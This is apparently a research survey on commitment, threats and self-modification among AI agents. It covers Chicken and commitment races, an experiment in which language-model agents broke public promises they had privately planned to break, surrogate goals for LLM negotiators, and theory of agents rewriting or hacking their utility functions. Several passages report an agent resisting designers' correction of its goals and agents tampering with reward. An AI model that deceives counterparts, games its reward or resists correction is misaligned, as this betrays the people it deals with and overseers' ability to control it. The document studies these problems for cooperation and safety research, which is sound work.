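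Letting both drivers bind themselves can leave both worse off. Without commitments, there is an equilibrium in which each driver goes straight half the time. They crash in 25% of games and average 1.5 points each. Suppose both can first decide, at the same moment, whether to bind themselves to going straight, and that they play as before if neither does. In the equilibrium where both drivers behave alike, each binds itself 60% of the time. Against such an opponent, binding earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points on average, and staying free earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2, so neither driver can gain by changing. Both bind themselves and crash in 36% of games, and both stay free and crash in another 4%. The crash rate therefore rises from 25% to 40%, and each driver's average falls from 1.5 points to 1.2.

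In other equilibria, only one driver commits, but the drivers need some way to decide which one. Hutter's opponent-aware learners ran into a similar problem when each kept going straight, expecting the other to give way.

Conditional commitments help here too, though they rely on a threat. Suppose each driver has a device that yields to an identical device and goes straight against anything else. Both drivers then yield and get 2, and a driver who switches to another device gets at most 1. This device and an unconditional commitment to go straight can each be part of an equilibrium, but not the same equilibrium, because if A brings the device and B has committed to going straight, they crash.

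### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that consequentialists, agents that choose whatever they expect to have the best results, may want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. He called these claims vaguely stated and weakly held, but added in 2020 that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

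Agents feel pressure to hurry because, in this game, a consequentialist yields to an opponent who has already committed. Suppose B knows that A will decide what to do only after checking whether B has locked its wheel. B can lock its wheel and count on A to yield, so A gets 1 point. If A instead locks its own wheel without checking, and B finds out in time, B yields and A gets 3. Each agent therefore gains by committing before it learns about the other.

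An agent's ability to predict the other matters as well as its speed. If A can predict B's reasoning well enough, it may work out that B will commit, which gives A a reason to yield before B has done anything. A might therefore do better to commit before it thinks about B at all. If B does the same, both agents could make permanent decisions when they know the least.

An AI system capable of doing serious damage could still enter such a race, however clever it is, because understanding the danger doesn't remove the incentive to commit. The drivers in the calculation above know exactly how bad a crash would be, and each still commits 60% of the time. An agent that is very good at solving problems alone might also be bad at avoiding these races, and its developers could build in a poor commitment before the agent can question it.

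Alternatively, knowledge may matter more than speed, since a well-informed agent can choose better commitments. This helps against an opponent that hasn't committed yet. But if the opponent has permanently locked its steering wheel, the agent can only swerve and score 1 or crash and score 0, however much it knows.

A more promising reply is that agents don't have to reward bullies. If B expects A to go straight against anyone who locks the wheel to exploit A, B expects a payoff of 0 from committing and has no reason to try. This policy deters other consequentialists as long as they know about it. However, A has to crash if it meets an opponent that has committed anyway, and the policy is itself an early commitment. Two agents that disagree about what counts as exploitation could also punish each other.

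A mandatory waiting period might prevent some accidents. Agents would announce their commitments, see what others had announced, and then confirm or withdraw. Two drivers who had both announced that they would go straight could still back out. But each would prefer the other to withdraw, so both could hold out until the waiting period ended. An agent that could commit immediately by some other means would also have little reason to take part.

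I find the basic argument convincing for games like Chicken if commitments are permanent and others can see them. It is much less clear how often real agents will meet those conditions. For example, if B can't verify that A has locked its wheel, A gains nothing by rushing to lock it.

### Learning to commit to a joint plan

The agents in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* have a safer kind of commitment. Each round has three stages:

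1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. The agents see all the proposals, and each decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the plan. If anyone refuses, they all choose their actions freely.

Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma propose to cooperate. If both then commit, each gets 2. If either refuses, both are free to defect and get 1. An agent that proposes to defect can expect the other to refuse. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and neither agent has to reveal its code, though mutual defection is still an equilibrium too.

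Each agent has separate small neural networks for proposing, committing and acting. An ordinary reinforcement learner treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. In the paper's method, differentiable commitment learning, each agent also works out how changing its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit. Because a yes-or-no decision gives the algorithm no gradual change to follow, the researchers use a smooth approximation during training. Agents have access to each other's actual policies in the centralised version and estimate them in the decentralised version.

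The researchers also tested an optional rule that penalises proposals during training if the joint plan leaves any agent worse off than it would be acting independently. The rule helps agents find good deals, but it also means the training itself discourages one-sided proposals.

The experiments compared the method with independent learners, with the MOCA contract method of Christoffersen and colleagues, and with a mediator trained to maximise the total reward. The new method reached mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although the decentralised version got there less steadily. Its agents defected when there was no joint commitment. They also learned to refuse any plan in which they would cooperate while the other agent defected, so an opponent that always proposed defection could not exploit them.

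Independent learners and MOCA both ended in mutual defection. Christoffersen and colleagues had reported full cooperation with contracts in the same game, but the new experiment did not give MOCA a hand-designed set of contracts to choose from. The MOCA result shows how much the earlier success depended on those contracts, but it doesn't show that committing to actions works better than well-designed payments. The mediator came second when it was free to maximise the total reward, but a version constrained to respect the agents' own interests did not settle on either cooperation or defection.

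Two other games had more than one step. In the first, two agents started at opposite ends of a row of four squares. For each square an agent advanced, it gained 1 point per step and the other agent lost 2. Only agents using the new method learned to stay at their own ends.

In the second, an agent could give up 1 point so that the other gained 2. No single-round deal could benefit both, so the researchers let agents commit to several rounds at once. The agents learned to take turns, which earned each 1 point every two rounds. This result depended on how many rounds ahead the researchers let them commit.

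The method also worked with larger groups in a public goods game, where agents accepted over 99% of joint plans. But judging by the totals, some plans seem not to have required every agent to contribute. If each agent can contribute 1 point, and the pot grows by half before everyone shares it equally, each contribution adds 0.5 points to the group's total. Groups of two and three agents came very close to the maximum. Groups of five reached 1.99 out of 2.5, about what they would get if four agents contributed and one did not.

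The four contributors would still accept such a plan, because each would get back 1.2 points for every point it put in. In a group of three, two contributors would only break even, which may explain why all three contributed. Groups of ten reached 3.66 out of 5. Requiring everyone's consent ensures that nobody does worse than with no deal, but it doesn't ensure that the work is divided equally.

The experiment also excludes commitment races, because a plan binds nobody until every agent has accepted it. No agent can commit alone and leave the others to respond. The results therefore support voluntary joint commitments, but they don't test the unilateral commitments that make Chicken dangerous.

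### Announcements that nobody enforces

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested whether language models stick to their announcements when nothing forces them to. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan that covered its intended action and what it would announce. The agents then made public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. After seeing all the announcements, they chose their real actions in private.

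The prompts instructed the agents to maximise their outcome and contained nothing about keeping promises. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other.

An agent broke its promise if its final action differed from its own announcement. The table shows how often this happened when all five agents ran on the same model, over 20 runs of each game:

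| Game | The problem | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Everyone splits the bill, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | The bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catching too many fish destroys the stock | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Everyone loses if nobody volunteers, but each prefers that someone else does | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
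| Public Goods | Each gains by keeping its tokens out of a shared pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | Effort is costly, and the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Each model's honesty varied from game to game. Llama broke about 10% of its promises in the fishing game and nearly all of them in the bar game. Claude never broke a promise in Weakest Link, where agents that trust each other can all do well by making the maximum effort.

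Breaking a promise wasn't always selfish, either. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents promised to order the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 points each. Llama agents promised to order the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99, almost the full 3 points for cooperating. Honest agents didn't always cooperate. Claude kept ordering the expensive dish in this game, but it broke all its promises in the first round and only 6% in the second, because by then it usually said it would order that dish.

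El Farol Bar is the closest of these games to Chicken, because an agent can keep others away by convincing them it will go. Llama's payoffs show that its agents almost always stayed home, so they must have been announcing that they would go. Two of them could have gone and earned 10 points each. Binding announcements would have helped if only two agents had made them, but if all five had been bound by their actual announcements, they would have overcrowded the bar and lost 5 points each.

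The models had already planned in private to break many of the promises they broke. GPT-5.2 had planned to break nearly all of those it broke in the Diner's Dilemma, but only 4.5% of those it broke in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it seems to have reacted to what others announced. Shi and colleagues note that a written plan may not reflect what produced the model's decision.

In mixed groups, a single Llama agent that announced first scored far below the others. It averaged 0.82 points when dining with four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 when dining with four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments while the other models treated them as cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs.

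That explanation doesn't fit every result. When two Llama agents played the dining game with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 points more than the GPT-5.2 agents. Still, it would be unwise to assume that models from different companies interpret a promise the same way.

### Giving language models a binding move

Shi and colleagues did not test binding announcements, so their results can't show how much enforcement would have changed. Comparing them with *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* can't show this either, because that experiment used small networks trained for each game. The contracts in CoopEval and CT-Bench do bind language models, but only after all the players agree.

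Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to let a language model irrevocably bind itself in Chicken or bargaining without the other side's consent. A simple one could use the Chicken payoffs above and let each model lock its wheel before play. Some pairs would choose in turn, so that the second model saw what the first had done, and others would choose at the same time. A third group could only claim to have locked their wheels. In bargaining, the equivalent move would be a final demand that the model could not lower.

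If the models followed their incentives, the first to choose would lock its wheel and the other would yield. When they chose simultaneously, both would lock their wheels in 36% of games under the equilibrium in which they use the same strategy. A much higher rate would suggest that the models were more eager to commit than the payoffs justify.

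## What happens when an agent's goals or code can be changed?

Two drivers who both lock their steering wheels crash because each expected the other to yield. Threats can go wrong in the same way, when one side refuses to give in because it thinks a threat is a bluff and the other side then carries it out. A surrogate goal can make this mistake much less harmful, though it doesn't prevent it.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers.

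Before any of this happens, Bob can give his agent an extra goal. He tells it to care about Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it cares about her spending $100 on hostile adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is as likely to give in as before. But if the agent refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where he then worked. Baumann named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). In his example, a person who fears death threats comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. He doubts that people could change their own goals like this, but thinks designers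 might do it for an AI system.

### Who gains if Alice carries out the threat

Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and earn Alice $200, and that the adverts would cost Bob $500 in lost sales. The possible results are:

| | Alice threatens adverts | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent gives in** | Alice +$200, Bob −$200 | Alice +$200, Bob −$200 |
| **The agent refuses and Alice backs down** | Alice $0, Bob $0 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |
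| **The agent refuses and Alice goes ahead** | Alice −$100, Bob −$500 | Alice −$100, Bob $0 |

The two columns differ only in the last row, where Bob saves $500 and Alice is no worse off. If the agent gives in 70% of the time and Alice always follows through, she expects to make $110 with either threat, while Bob's expected loss falls from $290 to $140.

Bob doesn't need to know any of these probabilities, because the change hurts nobody in any row. Other defences are harder to get right. If Bob's agent committed never to give in, Alice would lose her expected $110 and might retaliate. If Bob paid Alice to leave him alone, he would have to work out how much she could otherwise extract from him.

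A surrogate goal does nothing to stop extortion itself. In the example, Bob still loses the market 70% of the time. Baumann presents the idea as a solution only to the damage from threats that someone carries out, and suggests combining it with other defences.

### Improvements that don't depend on predicting the outcome

Bob's change is a safe Pareto improvement because it leaves nobody worse off, no matter what would have happened without it. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in 2022, in a study of people who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, each representative shares the goals of the person it represents, but the people can agree to give their representatives different goals. Surrogate goals are a special case of this.

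The method assumes that players never choose a strictly dominated action, so removing one doesn't change how they play. It also assumes that players treat isomorphic games alike. Two games are isomorphic if their actions can be matched up so that each player's payoffs in one game are its payoffs in the other, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this works in a version of Chicken where the second driver has an extra option, to concede:

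| | Driver 2 dares | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Driver 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it never concedes. Both drivers would like to avoid a crash, but they may not be able to agree on a result. If each expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5 points. A deal would then have to give them 10 points in total, but the game provides at most 8.

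They can instead agree to play a token game. Each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and a binding agreement sets out what they will really do for each pair of answers. The agreement can make use of conceding and can move points from one driver to the other. It produces these payoffs:

| | Driver 2 writes "swerve" | Driver 2 writes "dare" |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 writes "swerve"** | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
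| **Driver 1 writes "dare"** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |

For example, if Driver 1 writes "dare" and Driver 2 writes "swerve", Driver 1 really dares and Driver 2 concedes. They score 8 and 0, and Driver 1 then transfers 3 points to Driver 2. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve, for an average of −2 points each.

Every payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the token game has the same structure as Chicken without the option to concede. Each driver should therefore write the move they would otherwise have made, "dare" or "swerve". Neither ends up worse off, whatever the two moves are. A driver loses 2 points in a crash instead of 9, and gets 3 points instead of 1 for swerving against a driver who dares.

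Much here depends on the assumption that players treat isomorphic games alike. This is reasonable for an agent that looks only at payoffs. But a language model may react differently to a threat to burn money and a threat to buy adverts, even if it is told that they are equivalent. The designer of such a model has to make it play the two games alike.

Safe improvements can also come from programs that read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that renegotiate. They first compute what their default versions would have done and, if the result is wasteful, replace it with one that is better for both sides.

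Changing a representative's goals requires more trust than playing a token game. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) argue that other players would need to see in detail how the representative makes decisions. That may be possible for software but not when people decide for themselves. In a token game, the players keep their own goals, and an observer or a court can check afterwards whether they did what the agreement required.

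Token games also seem to help more often. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. Token games with payments, or with agreements to destroy some of a player's payoff, made safe improvements possible much more often than changed goals did. However, players can still disagree about which improvement to choose, and changed goals tended to make that disagreement easier to settle. Because the payoffs were random, the results are weak evidence of how often either method would help in real negotiations.

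### What a surrogate goal needs

The two threats must cost Alice the same. If burning money costs her more than the adverts, she will keep threatening adverts. If it costs her less, threats become more attractive, and Bob may face more of them. Baumann also warns that a threatener might punish anyone who tries to make threats less profitable, and would do so by targeting something the victim really cares about.

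Equal spending doesn't guarantee equal cost. Suppose the adverts also won Alice $30 of new business, so her $100 campaign cost her a net $70. Bob's agent should then treat burning $70, not $100, as equivalent to the campaign, but Bob may not know about the $30. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) identifies such private information as a major obstacle. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) develops a mathematical model of a threatener that alone knows how much it would lose from each threat, for example in reputation.

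Bob's agent must also respond to both threats in the same way. If it gives in less often when Alice threatens to burn money, she will go back to threatening adverts, and if it gives in more often, Bob will lose the market more often. Even if it gives in equally often to both, Alice has no reason to prefer one threat over the other, so she might threaten adverts anyway. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to adverts, so that Alice would prefer threatening to burn money. But if Alice never noticed the surrogate goal, Bob's agent would then respond to ordinary threats differently from how he wanted.

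Outside such threats, the new goal shouldn't change what the agent does. Bob doesn't want his agent to spend his money stopping strangers from burning their own. Baumann chose a very specific sphere because nobody is likely to make one by accident. He also suggests a dormant goal that matters only when someone makes a threat. The agent would then have to tell threats from ordinary bargaining, which can be difficult. A customer who says "lower the price or I'll shop elsewhere" is probably just bargaining, even though the statement sounds like a threat.

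Finally, Alice has to believe that the agent has the goal, because she chooses her threat based on what she thinks the agent cares about. If she doesn't believe it, she threatens adverts and Bob is no worse off than he was without the goal. An agent that already has the goal would rather keep it secret, since a rival who doesn't know about it can't exploit it. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. Alternatively, Alice could check for the goal by inspecting or simulating the agent, if she could understand what she found.

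These conditions get harder to meet when several people care about the same thing. Suppose a woman and all her relatives want her to stay alive, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. A threatener may then prefer to threaten her life, because that puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat against one surrogate goal puts pressure on only one person. Sharing one surrogate goal would solve this problem, but they would have to agree on it, and some might do better by choosing another.

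### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals when they published theirs in April 2026. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, ScamCo, a fraudulent company, tries to sell a restaurant owner an expensive directory listing. In the default version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as it would have spent on spreading the rumours. In a third version, it makes a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

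In each scenario, the model had to choose whether to give in to a threat. The researchers asked it 20 times per scenario to estimate how likely it was to give in. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Such a model treats default and surrogate threats alike even without a surrogate goal, so researchers can't use it to test whether a method works.

Other models gave in to almost any threat. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspect that models learned this from their training text, where someone who makes a strange threat usually has a reason to think it will work. They solved both problems by using a long prompt to instruct models to give in to highly effective threats and never to silly ones. This prompt therefore partly produced the behaviour that the surrogate goal had to match.

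They compared four ways of giving a model the goal:

- **Prompting.** The prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to treat the burning of $1,000 like $1,000 spent on harming the user. It also gives examples of what counts as a surrogate threat.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer the corresponding default threats.
- **Three separate steps.** One request asks whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second request rewrites it as an ordinary threat. A third request, which never mentions surrogate goals or burning money, asks the model to respond.
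- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This works in the same way, but a model fine-tuned on pairs of threats does the rewriting.

In David's case, the three-step method would detect the threat to burn money and replace it with a threat to spread rumours. The model would then decide how to respond to the new threat. If it saw the original threat while deciding, it might refuse because it knew David was in no real danger.

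The researchers fine-tuned the model on 69 scenarios and tested it on another 32. In the simplest version, they took the model's own answers to default threats and trained it to give those answers to surrogate threats. This worked surprisingly well, even though the reasoning in the answers never mentioned burning money. It also worked better than training on answers from GPT-4, a more powerful model.

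#### Measuring the match

For each scenario, the main measure is the squared difference between how often a model gives in to a surrogate threat and how often it originally gave in to the default threat. If the original rate was 60% and the new rate is 50%, the result is 0.1² = 0.01. The final score is the average over all scenarios, and lower is better. Comparing only the overall rates would miss important failures, because a model could give in to both kinds of threat half the time but in completely different scenarios.

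Random variation would also inflate the raw score. If a model gave in to each threat half the time, the squared difference between two sets of 20 answers would still average 0.025. The researchers subtract an estimate of this noise, which can push a score slightly below zero. A true score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, followed closely by the three-step method, while prompting did much worse. This ranking was the same across the language models. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to default threats almost unchanged, but prompting altered them.

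The comparison between the top two methods is less certain than their lead over prompting. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which often refused to translate threats, so the three-step method produced valid results with that model for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The three-step method also has a built-in advantage, because a model that detects and translates a threat correctly then responds only to an ordinary threat, so its final response must match its usual behaviour.

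#### Side effects

To see whether the goal spread beyond threats, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning although nobody was threatening to burn it. Some were meant to be confusing, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house with the family's savings inside. These are the approximate changes in how often models chose to save the money:

| Method | Change in behaviour |
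|---|---|
| Three steps | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with reasoning before the answer | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning combined with the prompt | About 9 points |
| Prompting, with an immediate answer | Over 10 points |

The three-step method does well because it changes nothing when it finds no surrogate threat. Prompting had other unwanted effects on some models. Claude 3 Opus scored much worse on standard ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores stayed about the same, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements about goals and character. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on ability scores.

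GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus date from 2023 and 2024, so these results may not hold for current models. A newer model might follow the simple prompt more accurately, making the other methods less necessary. It might also reason more about why burning money is harmless and decide to ignore the threat.

The experiment tested only part of what a surrogate goal needs, namely whether models responded equally to both threats and whether the goal interfered with other tasks. The researchers set the two threats' costs equal, and no threatener had to choose between them. The experiment did not show that a rival would believe in the goal or switch to threatening to burn money. The three-step method might be easier to verify than fine-tuning because the goal is in readable prompts and code instead of the model's weights, but a rival would still need proof that the agent was running that code.

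There were also only two options, giving in or refusing. In practice, Bob's agent might respond to hostile adverts with a positive campaign of its own, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

### When the agent makes the change itself

In all of these cases, someone else chose the agent's new goal, but the agent may later have its own reasons to change it. Baumann notes that the agent might want to delete the surrogate goal so that nobody can threaten it. Or it might protect the platinum sphere, which it now cares about, by adding another meaningless goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, considered this a fatal flaw. Baumann thinks it is solvable, for instance by making the agent care about keeping its goals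 as they are.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would want to rewrite itself. In the paper's model, the agent chooses an action at each step and can also choose a new policy or utility function for the next step. A utility function scores each situation between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the total score, with later scores counting for less.

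One of their examples is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it would score an average of 0.6 per step by playing chess properly. If it used the bug, it would stop trying to win, and would average only 0.1 by its original standard. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, a steady score of 1 adds up to 10 over time. Three kinds of agent would see the choice differently:

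| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of playing on | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, assuming that it will go on playing as now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its current goal, allowing for how its play will change | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug to change its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to using it, so it could damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone, because changing it would make its future self play worse chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, even if it can make any change at any time.

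This stability means that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they gave it the wrong goal. It may also modify itself to stop learning if learning would change its goal, or to stop exploring if exploring would lower its expected score. The theorem covers only changes to the agent, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chessboard program to make it report victories.

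#### Small errors that grow

The theorem assumes an agent that always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found that self-modification can make an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially if the agent sometimes chooses actions slightly worse than the best one.

This happens because the agent gives the distant future little weight. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, a one-point loss 44 steps from now counts as only 0.0097 points today. An agent that tolerates errors of up to 0.01 could therefore accept a rewrite that causes this loss, even though it will lose the full point when that step arrives.

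In the worst case, the value lost after t steps is ε/γ^(t−1), where ε is the size of error the agent tolerates and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The most the agent can lose is 1/(1−γ). With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps and reaches the maximum of 10 after about 67. The loss grows more slowly if the agent gives more weight to the future. With γ at 0.99, it takes about 229 steps to grow tenfold.

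Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this model. Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, beliefs about the world or discount rates. These agents lose some value, but self-modification doesn't make the loss grow, because they see no reason to make themselves worse. With the same γ, an agent with an error of 0.01 in its goal loses at most about 0.2 points, however long it runs.

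These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. The agents in their model can rewrite themselves without limit, and no human can step in to correct them. Still, the result makes the earlier theorem less reassuring, because no real agent optimises perfectly.

The whisky and gold environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a simple test of self-modification for reinforcement-learning agents. An agent crosses a small grid to reach some gold and can drink whisky on the way for a small reward. After drinking, most of its moves are random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Some learning methods estimate the value of an action as if the agent will make the best possible moves from then on. An agent trained this way can overlook the effect of the whisky, much as an ignorant agent overlooks the effect of a rewrite. However, the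 whisky changes how the agent acts but not its goal.

#### Changing goals to influence a rival

Everitt and colleagues, and later Tětek and colleagues, assume that the rest of the world doesn't react to an agent's changes to itself. That assumption makes sense for a buggy chess program running alone, but not for bargaining, where surrogate goals work only because a rival sees the new goal and responds to it.

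Once rivals can respond, even a realistic agent may want to change its goals. In the earlier game of Chicken, a crash was worth 0 and yielding alone was worth 1. Suppose one driver rewrites its goal so that a crash is worth 1.5 to it. Going straight is then its best choice whatever the other driver does, and a rival who can see this will yield. The driver gets 3 points, which is also the best possible result under its original goal.

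Giving itself an aggressive goal has the same effect for an agent as locking the steering wheel in a game of Chicken, and if both sides do it, they crash. A surrogate goal, which protects an agent from threats, avoids this because it takes nothing from the other side. An agent free to choose might still prefer the aggressive goal, since it could gain more from that than from protection.

None of these studies lets an agent choose its own goal or prompt before it bargains with another agent. The work on rational self-modification is theoretical, the agent in the whisky test has no opponent, and Oesterheld and colleagues chose the surrogate goal themselves. The agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games could rewrite their programs between rounds, but not the instructions that set their goals. These studies therefore can't show whether a language model would choose a goal that protects it,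 choose one that intimidates its rival, or keep its original goal.

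## Do granted abilities behave like abilities that develop on their own?

An experimenter can give an agent a surrogate goal with a prompt, but nobody has tested whether a rival would believe the goal is real. Other granted abilities raise fewer such doubts. For example, if a contract moves 1.5 points from a defector to the other player, it matters little to the players whether the experimenter's code or a bank transfers them.

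As a rough rule, this suggests that a granted ability should be close to the real one if an institution would supply it, as with escrow, enforced contracts and identity checks, but is only a stand-in if it would have to develop inside an agent, as with understanding another model's weights, binding itself reliably or changing its own goals.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They use "agent infrastructure" to mean technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with the world, as opposed to changes to the agent itself, such as further training. Traffic lights and roundabouts are like agent infrastructure because they change what a driver meets on the road, whereas driver training changes the driver.

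### Abilities that institutions could supply

An escrow service holds money for two parties until they meet agreed conditions. Suppose A and B each deposit 1.5 points with such a service before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. The service returns a cooperator's deposit and gives a defector's deposit to the other player. The payoffs are the same as under the earlier contract with a 1.5-point penalty, so an agent has the same reason to cooperate in both cases.

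However, the escrow service has to find out who defected, whereas the environment in a test game tracks every move. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a shared record maintained by many computers), can release money automatically, and the other side can read it before relying on it. Chan and colleagues expect such software to be more useful in the short term than legal threats or social norms, because it isn't clear how reliably language models respond to those. But if a deal depends on the condition of a building, someone has to report that condition to the program, and the report could be wrong or may leave out something the contract needed to cover.

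Experiments on reputation also rely on an institution that attaches each record to the right agent. In CoopEval, the environment did this. Outside such an environment, an agent with a bad record could return under a new name, or one person could run many agents that vouch for each other. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which means confirming the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent. The identity needn't be public. Banks already check who their users are, but Chan and colleagues knew of no comparable system for agents dealing with other agents.

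Real infrastructure could also include rollbacks, a proposed way to undo an agent's actions. For example, two users might agree to reverse a payment if a neutral third party finds that one user's agent tricked the other's into ignoring its safeguards. In CT-Bench, players could not get out of a structured contract once both had approved the terms. Rollbacks would protect agents that sign bad deals, but they would also make agents less certain that a good deal will stand.

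### Commitments on blockchains

Blockchains already enforce commitments with a lot of money at stake. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) draw on that experience to question researchers' assumptions about cooperating AI agents. They recommend blockchains as a testing ground, and several of them work for blockchain organisations, but much of their evidence concerns how blockchains go wrong.

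The operator of a mechanism can follow its published rules and still cheat the people who use it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are $100 and $60, an auctioneer who can see them can add a fake bid of $99, and the winner then pays $99 instead of $60.

On a blockchain, a block producer decides the order of transactions. If it sees a large purchase coming, it can buy first and then sell at the higher price that the purchase creates. This works because the trader's commitment is still binding. In most test games, the environment or mediator gains nothing from the outcome, so this problem can't arise.

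Agents might also attack commitments by flooding a network so that a rival's commitment never reaches the mediator, or by feeding false information to a contract. Opponent-aware learners like those in Hutter's experiments need accurate information about the other agent's policy. If a mediator supplied it, an agent could bribe the mediator to lie, and it's possible that no single agent could prove the lie. These are mostly predictions about AI agents, but Sun and colleagues also cite losses of $20 million from people exploiting commitments where cheating could pay much more than it cost.

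Most systems in use in 2023 monitored for cheating and punished it afterwards, which works badly when cheating occasionally brings an enormous gain. The alternative is a cryptographic proof that the agreed program really ran. Such a proof added 10 to 20 times the normal running time for a language model the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

Secure hardware may provide such assurance with less overhead. It runs a program in a protected part of a chip and lets outsiders check which program is running. *Conditional Recall*, which Sun co-wrote two years later, puts the performance overhead on Nvidia's Hopper chips at no more than 7%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a mathematical proof doesn't require trust in the chip. Researchers have also shown that attackers can learn secrets from secure hardware by studying its timing and memory use. Without some form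 of assurance, an agent could change its code after an opponent had inspected it, or keep a hidden copy of something it had promised to forget.

So the rough rule holds for the players' incentives but not for the mechanism's security. An experiment with perfectly enforced contracts can show how agents behave when enforcement is reliable, but not how often it would be reliable in practice.

### Abilities inside an agent

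The gap is wider when an agent has to understand another agent's mind. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Leskelä defines commitment ability as the ability to give others an accurate picture of what one will do, and considers how advanced AI systems might acquire it.

Early work on AI safety often assumed that advanced AI systems would have compact designs that similar systems could read. Deep learning instead produces large networks whose workings nobody planned in detail. Leskelä argues that if advanced systems come from similar methods, they could be as opaque to each other as people are. They might even be worse than people at judging each other's honesty, because people share an evolutionary history that prepared them for social life, while AI systems may be trained in very different ways.

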